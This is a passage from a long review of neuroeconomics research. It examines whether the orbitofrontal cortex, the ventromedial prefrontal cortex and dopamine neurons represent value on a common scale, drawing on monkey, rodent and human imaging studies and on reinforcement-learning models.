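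Camille and colleagues found that patients with OFC damage were more likely than healthy volunteers to make circular choices between combinations of foods, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai take this to mean that the damage disrupts "the very ability to compute and/or to compare any subjective value". That seems too strong, because they note in their own review that monkeys with central OFC damage still have normal basic preferences between foods. Some other part of the brain must therefore be able to support at least simple choices.

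Studies of rodents conflict more directly. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the medial OFC of rats as they chose between goods, and the rats' choices didn't change. The same laboratory had already silenced the lateral OFC in this task, also without effect. Silencing the medial OFC did disrupt the same rats' behavior in a task where each reward took more work than the last, so a failure to silence the neurons can't explain the result.

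By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* that when they silenced the lateral orbital area in mice choosing between juices, the relative value of the juices changed erratically and choices became less consistent. Ballesta and colleagues explain that mice without a working OFC fell back on habits, such as repeating their last choice or always licking on the same side.

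Differences between species may account for some of the conflict, since the rodent OFC may not correspond closely to the monkey's. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that different groups of rat neurons encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, with no sign that the two combine into a single value. Kuwabara and colleagues found the same three types of cell in mice as in monkeys, but the mouse cells encoded the values of locations instead of juices. Species differences can't explain all of the conflict, though, because Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both the ventrolateral OFC and part of the striatum for economic choices.

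The subregion probably matters too. Gardner and colleagues' medial OFC result is consistent with the monkey studies, in which medial lesions also didn't impair choices. (Human imaging, however, tends to find value signals nearer the middle of the brain than monkey recordings do.) The lateral OFC result is harder to reconcile with the mouse studies. It may depend on the task, since an animal that has practiced the same few choices for weeks might have learned which option to pick from each pair and no longer need to compare values. This explanation fits Miller and colleagues' rats, which seemed to use OFC values for learning but not for choosing.

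### How neat are the groups?

If the OFC does compare values, its layers might handle different parts of the comparison. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined this in 14 mice in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*. Odors came from the left and right, and each odor's smell indicated the type of juice while its strength indicated the amount. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found that layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex, represented different variables from the deeper layer 5. The timing of the signals suggested that one option is selected over the other in layer 5.

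That analysis assigned each neuron to a single variable. When Livi and colleagues dropped this restriction, about half the neurons encoded two or more variables, but the differences between layers remained. The circuit therefore doesn't seem to depend on each neuron encoding only one variable. The researchers haven't yet shown that silencing layer 5 prevents a choice. Their evidence is that some signals appear before others and help predict them.

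The finding is also relevant to the monkey experiments. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa, for example, labeled each neuron with the variable that fit it best. This assigns each responsive neuron to only one group, even if it has mixed selectivity, so the three groups may be less distinct than they appear.

### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

A more serious challenge is that OFC neurons may not represent the value of a whole option at all. Suppose one drink scores 2 for sweetness and 5 for the probability of getting it, while another scores 4 and 2. A monkey that cares equally about both could add up each drink's scores and compare the totals, 7 and 6. Or it could find the difference in sweetness and the difference in probability, then add them: (2 − 4) + (5 − 2) = 1. The first drink wins by 1 either way, but the second method never calculates the value of either drink.

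Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, had two monkeys choose between options that were each shown as a pair of colored bars, one for sweetness and one for probability. A bar's color determined whether taller or shorter was better. The monkeys made more mistakes when this rule differed between the two sweetness bars or between the two probability bars, but not when it differed between the two bars of one option. Their eyes also moved more often between bars for the same attribute than between the two bars of one option. Both findings suggest that the monkeys were comparing the options attribute by attribute, at least some of the time.

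The researchers recorded 322 OFC neurons. At any moment, only about 10% encoded both the sweetness and the probability of the chosen option in the same direction, as a neuron that tracks the option's overall value should. Between 20% and 30% encoded just one attribute.

Perkins and Rich found a comparison between the options only when they accounted for where the monkey was looking. About 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked at a sweetness bar, neurons tended to fire more if that sweetness was high and less if the other option's sweetness was high. The effects swapped when the monkey looked at the other sweetness bar. The same happened with probability. This gaze-dependent firing showed no tendency to combine an option's sweetness and probability.

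Perkins and Rich checked whether this pattern could arise simply because monkeys look at better options first. They simulated neurons that ignored gaze and ran the same analysis using the monkeys' real eye movements. Fewer than 1.5% of the simulated neurons appeared to follow gaze, about what chance would produce. The effect in the real neurons was modest, and no more than about 10% of them encoded any one attribute this way at a given moment.

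A defender of integrated value can reply that the task encouraged monkeys to compare attributes. Each attribute had its own bar, and the monkeys' choices fit a model that adds sweetness and probability better than one that multiplies them. In Ballesta and colleagues' experiments, an offer was a set of squares whose color showed the type of juice and whose number showed the amount, so a monkey couldn't look at one attribute without seeing the other. OFC neurons might represent whole options in the task with squares and separate attributes in the task with bars.

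The stimulation results are inconclusive, because a current that disrupted comparisons between attributes would also make choices less consistent. Comparing attributes still requires a common scale, since the monkey has to weigh a disadvantage of 2 in sweetness against an advantage of 3 in probability. If the OFC doesn't do this weighing, another area presumably does.

### A map of the task

The main alternative to the value theory is that the OFC represents where an animal is in a task. Robert Wilson, Yael Niv and colleagues proposed in 2014 that this "cognitive map" matters most when the animal can't see everything it needs to know. Suppose an animal earns a reward by alternating between two levers. The levers look the same on every trial, so the animal has to keep track of which one it pressed last. If it can't, each lever produces a reward half the time on average, and learning their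 values won't help.

Some recordings described by Padoa-Schioppa and Cai fit this theory well. In one study, Tsujimoto and colleagues cued monkeys either to stay with the target they had chosen on the previous trial or to shift to the other one. At the end of each trial, OFC neurons signaled which target the monkey had chosen. The monkey needed to remember its choice, but both targets could earn the same reward, so the signal didn't represent value.

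Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the neurons were encoding the identity of the chosen option, much as chosen juice cells do. Their version of the value theory includes identities as well as values, and covers any good that matters to the animal's behavior. The theory therefore fits more of the evidence, but it is also harder to distinguish from the map theory. If "the left target" counts as the identity of a good, a neuron that encodes it could equally be encoding the animal's place in the task.

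Evidence from hunger and thirst favors the view that orbitofrontal neurons track value, rather than only a map of how events are related. Barack describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond to an odor linked to a particular juice, and respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. The odor still predicts the same juice, so a map of only the relations between events would not change. A map could also include the animal's thirst, but it would then contain much of the information needed to work out the juice's value.

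Lesions could help separate the theories, because an animal without a map should struggle when rules change, even if it can still judge what each food is worth. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys with central OFC damage performed normally on tasks that required following rules or strategies, or noticing that two objects had swapped rewards. But in Capkova and colleagues' card-sorting data, OFC damage badly impaired rule learning, though cut fibers may explain part of that effect. Repeating the experiment with lesions that spare those fibers would be a fairer test of whether the OFC holds the map.

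## Shared value signals in human brain imaging

Monkeys can show how much they like a juice only through repeated choices, but people can say how much they would pay for almost anything. Researchers can therefore compare how much a person values very different goods, such as a snack and a book. If the brain uses a common currency, activity in some region should track those prices in the same way for every kind of good. The main candidate is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC).

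### Putting a price on goods

People tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it. Many researchers therefore use an auction devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) describe in *Economic value in the Brain*. A participant bids for an item, and a computer then draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the item at that price. Otherwise, the participant doesn't buy it.

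The best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. Suppose a snack is worth $3 to someone. If she bids $2 and the price turns out to be $2.50, she misses a bargain. If she bids $4 and the price turns out to be $3.50, she pays 50 cents too much.

Researchers then look for voxels whose signal follows the bids. In simplified form, they fit

signal = baseline + b × bid

separately for each category of goods. If b is reliably above zero for every category, the voxel passes what researchers call a conjunction test.

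In the best-known version, from 2009, Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people who were making real purchasing decisions about food, small consumer goods ("trinkets") and monetary gambles. Activity in a single area of the vmPFC rose with value for all three categories. The review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* adds that this held regardless of the reference point people used in their decisions.

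Other experiments found similar overlap. In *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards*, vmPFC signals for juice and money partly overlapped as people waited for them. *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* reports a shared signal in the ventral striatum for goods people buy for pleasure and goods they buy for use.

If a brain region represents value on a common scale, its activity should also predict the trades people make. Suppose a region's signal rises by 0.2 units for each dollar on offer and by 0.1 units when someone sees an attractive face. That person should then be willing to pay about 50 cents to see the face. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes research in which activity in the back of the vmPFC and the adjoining orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive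 faces, and between food and money. This is better evidence for a common scale than overlap, because two unrelated signals in the same location would match the exchange rate only by chance.

In their 2011 study of food and money, Levy and Glimcher also found that activity in part of the hypothalamus tracked only the value of food, and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex tracked only the value of money. They suggested that specialized areas first compute the value of each kind of reward, and the vmPFC then puts these values on one scale.

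### Pooling hundreds of scans

Most imaging experiments are small, so any one of them could give a misleading result. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 studies with 3,857 participants. For each point in the brain, they calculated the percentage of studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 millimeters, and compared it with the percentage expected if the peaks were scattered randomly. They excluded analyses that searched only preselected regions, because these would bias the results toward places where researchers already expected to find value signals.

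An effect is positive if the signal rises with value and negative if it falls. The table gives the highest percentage in each region. If a region has figures for both sides of the brain, the table uses the higher one. "None" means that the peaks did not cluster there more than expected by chance. The last four rows count only positive effects.

| Effects | vmPFC | Striatum | Anterior insula |
|---|---|---|---|
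| All positive effects | 23.5% | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| All negative effects | None | 15.6% | 26.0% |
| While deciding | 48.1% | 37.0% | None |
| On receiving an outcome | 24.3% | 37.9% | 13.6% |
| On receiving money | 26.8% | 46.3% | None |
| On receiving juice, music and other direct rewards | 36.4% | 30.3% | 24.2% |

Bartra and colleagues found both positive and negative effects of value on activity in parts of the striatum and in the anterior insula, a patch of cortex folded beneath the side of the brain. A region that responds to intensity would show both effects. Suppose its signal is 2 when someone wins $10, 0 when nothing happens and 2 when someone loses $10. The signal would rise with value in an experiment with only wins and fall with value in one with only losses. Bartra and colleagues suggest that this combination reflects arousal or salience, meaning how strongly an event demands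 attention.

Of the 200 studies that reported a positive effect anywhere in the brain, 112 found one in the vmPFC. Of the 77 that reported a negative effect, 12 found one there. For a region to qualify as carrying a general value signal, the researchers required positive effects to outnumber negative ones, and to appear both during decisions and on receipt of an outcome, for money as well as for direct rewards. Only the vmPFC and part of the ventral striatum met all of these criteria.

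There is much less evidence about losses. Only ten studies found any area where the signal was higher for a smaller penalty than for a larger one. The vmPFC might therefore respond to gains but not to losses, as Bartra and colleagues acknowledge. If so, its signal alone could not guide a choice between two fines, which requires a scale that extends below zero.

Bartra and colleagues found most of their studies by searching for "fMRI" and "reward". Newton-Fenner and colleagues object that receiving a reward also involves pleasure and positive feedback, which differ from an item's worth. They therefore included only experiments that used the auction, which left 24 studies with 731 participants. Seventeen of the 24 contributed to a cluster in the vmPFC, while at most five contributed to either the left or the right cluster in the ventral striatum. The vmPFC signal appeared whether people bid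 inside or outside the scanner. Areas on the right side of the frontal lobe responded more consistently when people bid during the scan, perhaps because bidding requires self-control.

The narrower analysis makes it less likely that the vmPFC signal is only a response to pleasant events. But both meta-analyses compare locations across experiments, so neither can show that one person's brain represents different goods with the same code.

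### Same place, different codes

One voxel might respond only to food and its neighbor only to trinkets, each gaining 2 units of signal for every extra euro someone would pay. Their average would rise by 1 unit per euro for both kinds of goods, so a blurred scan would show a perfect overlap. But a classifier trained on food would rely on the first voxel and fail completely on trinkets.

In 2013, McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty looked for a shared code for value across different kinds of goods. They scanned 13 people who bid up to €4 for food, trinkets and sums of money. After removing the smoothed signal that earlier studies had relied on, they trained classifiers to distinguish high-value items from low-value ones using the remaining brain activity. In a medial prefrontal area above the orbital surface, a classifier trained on any one category also worked on the other two.

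Lower down, in the medial OFC, the value codes were specific to one category of goods. Toward the back, a classifier could learn to decode the value of food, but it didn't generalize to other goods. Farther forward, the same was true of trinkets. McNamee and colleagues found a similar arrangement when they reanalyzed Chib and colleagues' data.

A brain with a common currency might still need separate value codes for different categories of goods. Thirst makes a soda more valuable and salted peanuts less so, and the brain can't make that adjustment if it stores only a single value for each. McNamee and colleagues found no code specific to money. They suggest this may be because money is useful only for what it buys, or because the screen displayed the amount of money, so participants had little to work out.

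One flaw in the experiment was that people pressed a button for every bid except zero, so a classifier might have detected the button press instead of the value. When the researchers left out the zero bids, they still found the shared code, but only at a more lenient statistical threshold. The older data are reassuring because those participants pressed a button on every trial.

A classifier that works across categories is much better evidence for a shared code than overlap is, but it can't show that individual neurons encode value across categories. A voxel might contain 1,000 neurons that fire more for valuable food and 1,000 others that fire more for valuable trinkets. Its signal would rise with value in both cases. If voxels with many neurons of one kind also had many of the other, the patterns across voxels would also be similar, so a classifier trained on food could work on trinkets.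 Monkeys have separate OFC neurons for the values of different juices, so this is realistic.

McNamee and colleagues' classifiers also distinguished only high value from low value. They could succeed even if €3 worth of food and €3 worth of trinkets produced different amounts of activity, as long as activity changed in the same direction with value for both.

### The price of a bundle

Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, tested the scale itself. Fourteen people bid on single items and on pairs of items, then made more than 900 choices each over three days of scanning. Bundles were worth less than the sum of their parts. On average, the bids fit

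value of bundle = 0.83 + 0.73 × (value of first item + value of second item)

so two $5 items together were worth about $8.13.

In several lateral and dorsomedial prefrontal areas, decoders trained on single items could predict the values of bundles, and vice versa. In the vmPFC, prediction was significant only from single items to bundles. The researchers found no area that represented the value of bundles alone.

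The scale, however, changed between single items and bundles. Participants bid an average of about $3.30 for a single item and $5 to $6 for a bundle, so a $4 item was better than average and a $4 bundle was worse. Activity in the vmPFC followed this relative value more closely than the bid in dollars, and each extra dollar had less effect on it for bundles. The two kinds of trial came in random order, so the adjustment must have been almost immediate, whereas monkey OFC neurons seem to adjust over many trials.

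Cross and colleagues conclude that their results don't support a common currency that stays fixed across contexts. Their experiment resembles Hayden and Niv's check, in which two cues together should evoke the same response as one cue worth as much as both. The vmPFC appears to fail this check, but participants never had to choose between a single item and a bundle. They compared each with a sum of money equal to their median bid for that type, so the task hardly required a scale that covered both.

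### What else rises with value

McNamee and colleagues' experiment offered only things people might want, so the shared code could partly reflect salience instead of value. To separate the two, an experiment has to include things people would pay to avoid.

Confidence can also be mistaken for value. People tend to be most confident about very good offers, which they accept, and very bad ones, which they refuse. If offers have values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, confidence might follow the squares of those values: 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Confidence and value would then rise together among the good offers alone.

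Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, separated value from confidence by offering 28 people money paired with painful shocks. While people considered an offer, vmPFC activity tracked its value but not their confidence. When they committed to a choice, it tracked their confidence instead. The vmPFC therefore seems to carry a value signal, but researchers who measure it a few seconds late could mistake confidence for value.

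The signal may also reflect a comparison between the options rather than the value of either one. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, people made choices that involved delays or risks. Activity in the vmPFC rose with the value of the chosen option minus that of the unchosen one, while activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex fell. A region that tracks this difference would respond more to an easier choice between $4 and $1 than to a harder one between $10 and $9, even though both options in the first pair are worth less.

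Even the direction of the signal can differ between species. Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017), in *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, scanned macaques and found that vmPFC activity reflected the value of the animals' choices, but with the opposite sign from the human signal. Bartra and colleagues note that roughly equal numbers of single neurons raise and lower their firing as value increases. A small imbalance between the two groups could make a voxel's signal either rise or fall with value, so it is risky to equate the signal in a human scan with the activity of value neurons in a monkey.

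Scans can also miss real value signals. *Appearance Matters*, a study of food packaging, found no link between vmPFC activity and how attractive people found the products. But the scanner picked up unexpectedly little signal from the lower prefrontal cortex, where signal loss is common.

### Choosing with a damaged vmPFC

Most of the causal evidence in people comes from patients with brain damage, because scans alone can't show whether vmPFC activity causes choices, and stimulation from outside the head mostly reaches the brain's surface. One well-known patient, EVR, had damage to the ventromedial and orbital parts of the prefrontal cortex. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing restaurants' menus, seating plans and management, and still fail to choose.

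Most patients have milder problems. According to the review *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), people with vmPFC damage can still make decisions readily. Some studies, but not all, found that they were more likely to change their minds when the same choice came up again, or to make circular choices. These effects were small. Results were also mixed on whether patients become more impatient or take more risks.

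In repeated choices, patients' preferences vary more but keep a consistent order. Noisy choices can make that order look circular. Suppose a healthy person picks apples over bananas and bananas over cherries 95% of the time each, and apples over cherries 99% of the time. If the three choices are independent, they form a circle in about 1% of rounds. If damage lowers those figures to 75%, 75% and 90%, circles appear in about 11% of rounds, although the person still likes apples best and cherries least. Circular choices alone therefore don't show that a patient has lost the ability to rank options.

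Damage to the vmPFC causes more consistent trouble when values change. Patients struggle when a good option turns bad, and they keep choosing cues for a food they have just eaten their fill of. They still report normal pleasure when they win money. These findings suggest that the vmPFC matters more for keeping values up to date than for enjoying rewards or making simple choices. The region may also matter when the parts of an option interact, as when sugar improves coffee but ruins soup. The review cites work suggesting that patients are worse at judging such combinations than at adding up separate qualities.

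The ventral striatum may help patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) keep making choices. Damage to the vmPFC moderately weakens people's tendency to act more vigorously for larger rewards, while damage to the ventral striatum and the neighboring pallidum abolishes it.

This is evidence against the vmPFC being the only region that represents value in a common currency, but these patients don't test that claim well. Most have damage on only one side, so the other side may take over. Slow-growing tumors can also give the brain time to reorganize before surgery. A typical study has about ten patients or fewer. If only the vmPFC put unlike goods on a common scale, a person who lost both sides should have no stable order of preference among them. Too few people have such damage to test this properly.

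## Dopamine and whether reward learning uses a single number

Policy-gradient and actor-critic learners need a common scale for rewards when they learn, even though they don't compare the values of options when they choose. Dopamine is the leading candidate for carrying such a scale in the brain. It is a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release into the striatum, the amygdala and much of the frontal cortex. According to the standard theory, these neurons all send the same number, a reward prediction error.

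### The temporal-difference rule

In the model that Capkova and colleagues fitted to their monkeys' card sorting, a value changes only once the outcome is known. Temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning, also updates values along the way, whenever the prospects improve or worsen:

error = reward + γ × next value − current value

A reward that comes one step later is worth γ times as much, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As in the card-sorting model, the value then changes by the learning rate α times the error.

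Suppose a light has a value of 0.8 and is followed by a drop of juice worth 1. The trial then ends, so the next value is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2. With an α of 0.1, the value of the light rises to 0.82. If the juice does not arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the value of the light falls to 0.72.

The light also produces an error. Just before it comes on, the animal has no reason to expect juice, so the current value is 0. If γ is 1, the error when the light appears is 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. With more training, this error grows toward 1 while the error at the juice shrinks toward 0. An earlier cue, such as a tone before the light, can then gain value from the light alone.

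### Recordings that matched the rule

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as this rule predicts. Unexpected juice set off a burst of spikes. Once a cue reliably came before the juice, the burst came at the cue and the juice itself had little effect. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. The drop is the most telling result, because nothing happens in the outside world at that moment. Only a stored prediction can explain it. (AI researchers have since borrowed the name "dopamine neurons" for some units inside language models.)

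More recent work has found part of the circuit that could do the subtraction. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* describes a loop between dopamine neurons and cells in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Dopamine strengthened these cells' responses to whatever stimulus had just occurred, and the cells drove the dopamine neurons. When the researchers stimulated the cells steadily, dopamine activity settled below its baseline, and faster stimulation lowered it further. The paper notes that the rule predicts this. If the value stays at V and no reward comes, the error is γV − V. With a γ of 0.9, that is −0.1 for a value of 1 and −0.2 for a value of 2.

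*Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes a proposal that the early part of the dopamine burst helps the brain work out which unexpected events the animal's own actions caused, rather than signaling an error about reward.

### A currency for learning

Suppose an animal has two levers. The left one gives food half the time and the right one always gives water. The reward signal is 1 for food and 0.4 for water, so the left lever yields 0.5 on average and the right lever 0.4. An animal that presses both equally often will come to expect 0.45 per press. The average error is then 0.05 after a left press and −0.05 after a right press, so the tendency to press left grows. If water counted for 0.6 instead, the animal would expect 0.55, the signs would flip, and the tendency to press right would grow.

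How much food is worth relative to water determines which habit forms, even in an animal that doesn't use values to choose. If dopamine neurons send a single error signal to every region that learns from them, that signal is a common currency for learning.

### The same scale for juice, risk and food

If this theory is right, dopamine neurons should respond equally to cues for very different rewards that the animal likes equally. Testing this requires more than one kind of reward. Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine prediction error responses integrate subjective value from different reward dimensions*, tested it in two monkeys. Six pictures signaled different combinations of juice type and risk. For example, some signaled 0.45 ml of juice, and others an even chance of 0.3 or 0.6 ml. The researchers worked out how much blackcurrant juice each monkey would accept in place of each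 picture's reward, which put all six rewards on one scale.

They then showed the pictures one at a time and recorded from 77 dopamine neurons. Pictures that a monkey valued equally produced indistinguishable responses, even when they predicted different rewards. The responses also matched each monkey's preferences. One monkey cared about the type of juice but not about these small risks, and its neurons distinguished only the juices. The other preferred risky options, and its neurons responded more to them. In a further experiment, one monkey saw pictures for juice and for a mash of banana, chocolate and hazelnut, and 15 of 20 neurons responded according to the value of both.

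Two other experiments support the link with subjective value. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* used gambles that always gave 0.15 ml more or less juice than their average, and found that dopamine responses depended on how much the monkey cared about that difference. *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* had monkeys bid for juice under auction rules also used in research with people. The first part of the dopamine response only marked that something had appeared, but the second part followed the monkeys' bids, which varied from trial to trial for the same amount of juice.

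This is good evidence that dopamine neurons, taken together, carry a common scale, but weaker evidence that they all carry the same number. In Lak and colleagues' data, differences in value accounted for only about 28% of the variation in responses to the juice pictures and 45% in the experiment with food. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, but some of it has a pattern.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

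One pattern concerns how neurons weigh good surprises against bad ones. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and one channel of the learning system counts positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones. Its prediction, V, stops changing when the two balance:

3 × (10 − V) = 1 × V

which gives a V of 7.5. A channel with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5, and one that weighs both equally settles at the true average of 5.

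| Channel | Prediction for a certain 5 | Prediction for 0 or 10 | Error if the gamble unexpectedly pays 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Neutral | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Optimistic | 5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

The neutral channel makes the same prediction for the gamble and the certain reward. Comparing all three channels distinguishes the two options, because the predictions agree for the certain reward and spread out for the gamble. With enough channels, a learner can recover the whole range of likely rewards, an approach known as distributional reinforcement learning.

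Will Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons differ in this way. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarizes their finding that neurons varied in the size of reward at which their response switched from a dip to a burst, and in how strongly they responded to good and bad surprises. These two properties were correlated, as they are in the table, where the optimistic channel's error turns positive only for rewards above 7.5. Dabney's team could also decode the distribution of rewards from the neurons' activity.

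These differences add information, but every channel still measures reward in the same units, and here their predictions average 5, which is correct. The channels rank the options differently, with the optimistic one placing the gamble above the certain 5 and the pessimistic one placing it below. If the brain has a single attitude to risk, it must come from how later circuits combine the channels.

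### Patient and impatient neurons

Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. A learner with a single discount factor, γ, can't separate a reward's size from its delay using the discounted value alone. If γ is 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 2 after two seconds are both worth 0.5. A second channel with a γ of 0.9 values them at 0.9 and 1.62. Together, the two channels' values are enough to work out both the size and the delay of a reward.

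In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) taught mice that four odors predicted water after delays of 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. Some dopamine neurons responded strongly only to the odor for the shortest delay, while in others the response faded gradually as the delay grew. Across 50 neurons, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could use the whole set of responses to an odor to work out when the water was due.

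The differences seem to be properties of the cells themselves. The researchers recorded 43 neurons both in this task and as the mice moved along a virtual track toward a reward, and neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.45). But the neurons' discounting did not predict how early the mice began to lick for water, so it remains unclear how the brain uses these differences.

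Averaging over several discount factors could explain why people and animals usually discount delayed rewards heavily at first and then more slowly. A single discount factor takes the same fraction off a reward's value for every second of delay. If a brain averaged two channels with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per second, a reward would lose 30% of its value in the first second but only about 10% of its remaining value in the eleventh.

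Sousa (2024) combined the two kinds of variety in a model that learns how likely each reward size is at each delay. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the work took place, describes dopamine neurons in this view as a map of possible rewards across time and size.

Differences in patience among dopamine neurons, like differences in optimism, add detail to a common scale of value, but they leave more for later circuits to resolve. A channel with a discount factor (γ) of 0.5 assigns a higher value to a reward of 1 after one second than to a reward of 1.5 after two, while a channel with a γ of 0.9 ranks them the other way. Masset and colleagues could explain the activity on the virtual track equally well with one value estimate shared by all the neurons or with a separate estimate for each, and they suspect the answer is in between. The mice worked only for water, so the experiment can't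 show whether a neuron with a high γ responds to food and water alike.

Evidence from the striatum counts against the idea that dopamine broadcasts a single signal. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* measured dopamine release in three parts of the rat striatum. The time horizon for reward was longest in the ventral striatum, shorter in the dorsomedial part and shortest in the dorsolateral part. Different regions therefore learn from different prediction errors, even if all of them are about reward.

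### A dopamine signal without value

Some dopamine signals don't appear to be about reward at all. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the tail of the striatum, at its rear end. Mice heard a burst of tones and went to a port on the left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The researchers propose that dopamine in this region signals an action prediction error, which for the action a mouse takes is roughly

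error = 1 − predicted probability of that action

The formula for the error doesn't include reward. A new mouse that is equally likely to pick either port has an error of 0.5 whichever one it picks. Once it goes left after 95% of high tones, its error for going left after a high tone is 0.05.

The recordings fit this idea. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording, and the rise shrank as the mouse learned the task. The rise grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, even though the movement was already familiar. Making the reward larger or smaller than usual did not significantly change dopamine in the tail, whereas dopamine in the ventral striatum changed as a reward prediction error should.

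To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice made a choice. This didn't affect that choice, but over the session the mice increasingly chose the same side when they heard the same kind of sound. They didn't come to prefer places where they had received the stimulation, so it doesn't seem to have felt good.

In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, reward errors drive early learning, because a system that only repeats past actions can't discover which port gives a reward. A mouse that picks at random would just learn to keep picking at random. Once the mouse favors the correct port, action errors strengthen the habit and gradually take control of it. The mice learned in the same sequence. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum barely affected choices early in training, but the effect grew once a mouse was right more than about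 65% of the time. Mice without the dopamine supply to this region learned more slowly and never did as well.

This contradicts the claim that all dopamine learning uses one scale, because the error measures how unusual an action is and can't be converted into an amount of juice. But it doesn't add a second scale of value, because the tail learns to repeat choices that reward has already shaped. This copying matters more than the units for whether the brain has a centralized objective, since a well-trained mouse can act on stored links between sounds and movements without using the value that produced them. Similar links in monkeys last more than 100 days without reward.

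Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw the same in their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals.

In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that as rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum correlated with errors in predicting the cues. Release in the same regions later correlated with errors in predicting reward. This is a more awkward problem for the common scale, because if both kinds of surprise raise dopamine in the same place, a burst alone doesn't show that something good has happened. The receiving cells would need other input to distinguish the two kinds of error.

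### One signal for hunger and thirst, or several

The rule takes the reward as given, but a drop of water is more rewarding to an animal when it is thirsty. Homeostatic models calculate the reward from the state of the body. In a model by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, an animal has an ideal level of each thing it needs, and the reward from an event is how much closer the event brings the body to those levels.

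Suppose an animal is short of 3 units of food and 4 of water. In a simple version of the model, its distance from the ideal is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A unit of water cuts the distance to 4.24, for a reward of 0.76, while a unit of food cuts it to 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. After the animal has drunk 3 units, a unit of food brings a reward of 0.93 and another unit of water only 0.16. Hunger and thirst thus contribute to a single reward signal, and the relative value of food and water depends on how much of each the animal currently lacks.

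A learner that stores only the resulting totals will be slow to adjust when its needs change. In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) point to rats that had learned to associate one lever with sugary juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. When researchers first put them into a state like salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the salt lever, even though they had not yet tasted salt in that state. Under the basic temporal-difference rule, they would have kept choosing the sugar lever until they had tasted the salt again.

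Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, from a separate error, and weights these values by current need:

value = hunger × food value + thirst × water value

Suppose the left lever has a food value of 2 and the right lever has a water value of 3. With a hunger of 1 and a thirst of 0.5, the levers are worth 2 and 1.5, so the animal goes left. If hunger falls to 0.5 and thirst rises to 1, they are worth 1 and 3, and the animal goes right without any new learning. An animal could also make this switch by planning, if it knows what each lever delivers and how much it wants that now. But even fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behavior to their needs, and the researchers take this as a reason to look for a simpler mechanism.

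Their proposal moves the common scale from learning to choice. A single broadcast error requires food and water to be measured on one scale during learning, though choice can do without that scale. With separate errors, the animal can learn about each reward without an exchange rate and needs a common scale only when it adds up the values to choose. Evidence against a single error could therefore be evidence for a common currency at the moment of choice.

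To look for separate errors, Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed 19 of the neurons from the experiment with juice and banana mash. All 19 fired more for more valuable rewards, but in 7 the strength of the effect depended on the type of reward. One neuron's firing fell below baseline when the monkey saw the picture for the larger helping of mash, the monkey's second-favorite reward. Across neurons, the correlation between responses to the best juice and responses to the best food was close to zero, although neurons that responded most to one should also have responded most to the other if they all carried the same error.

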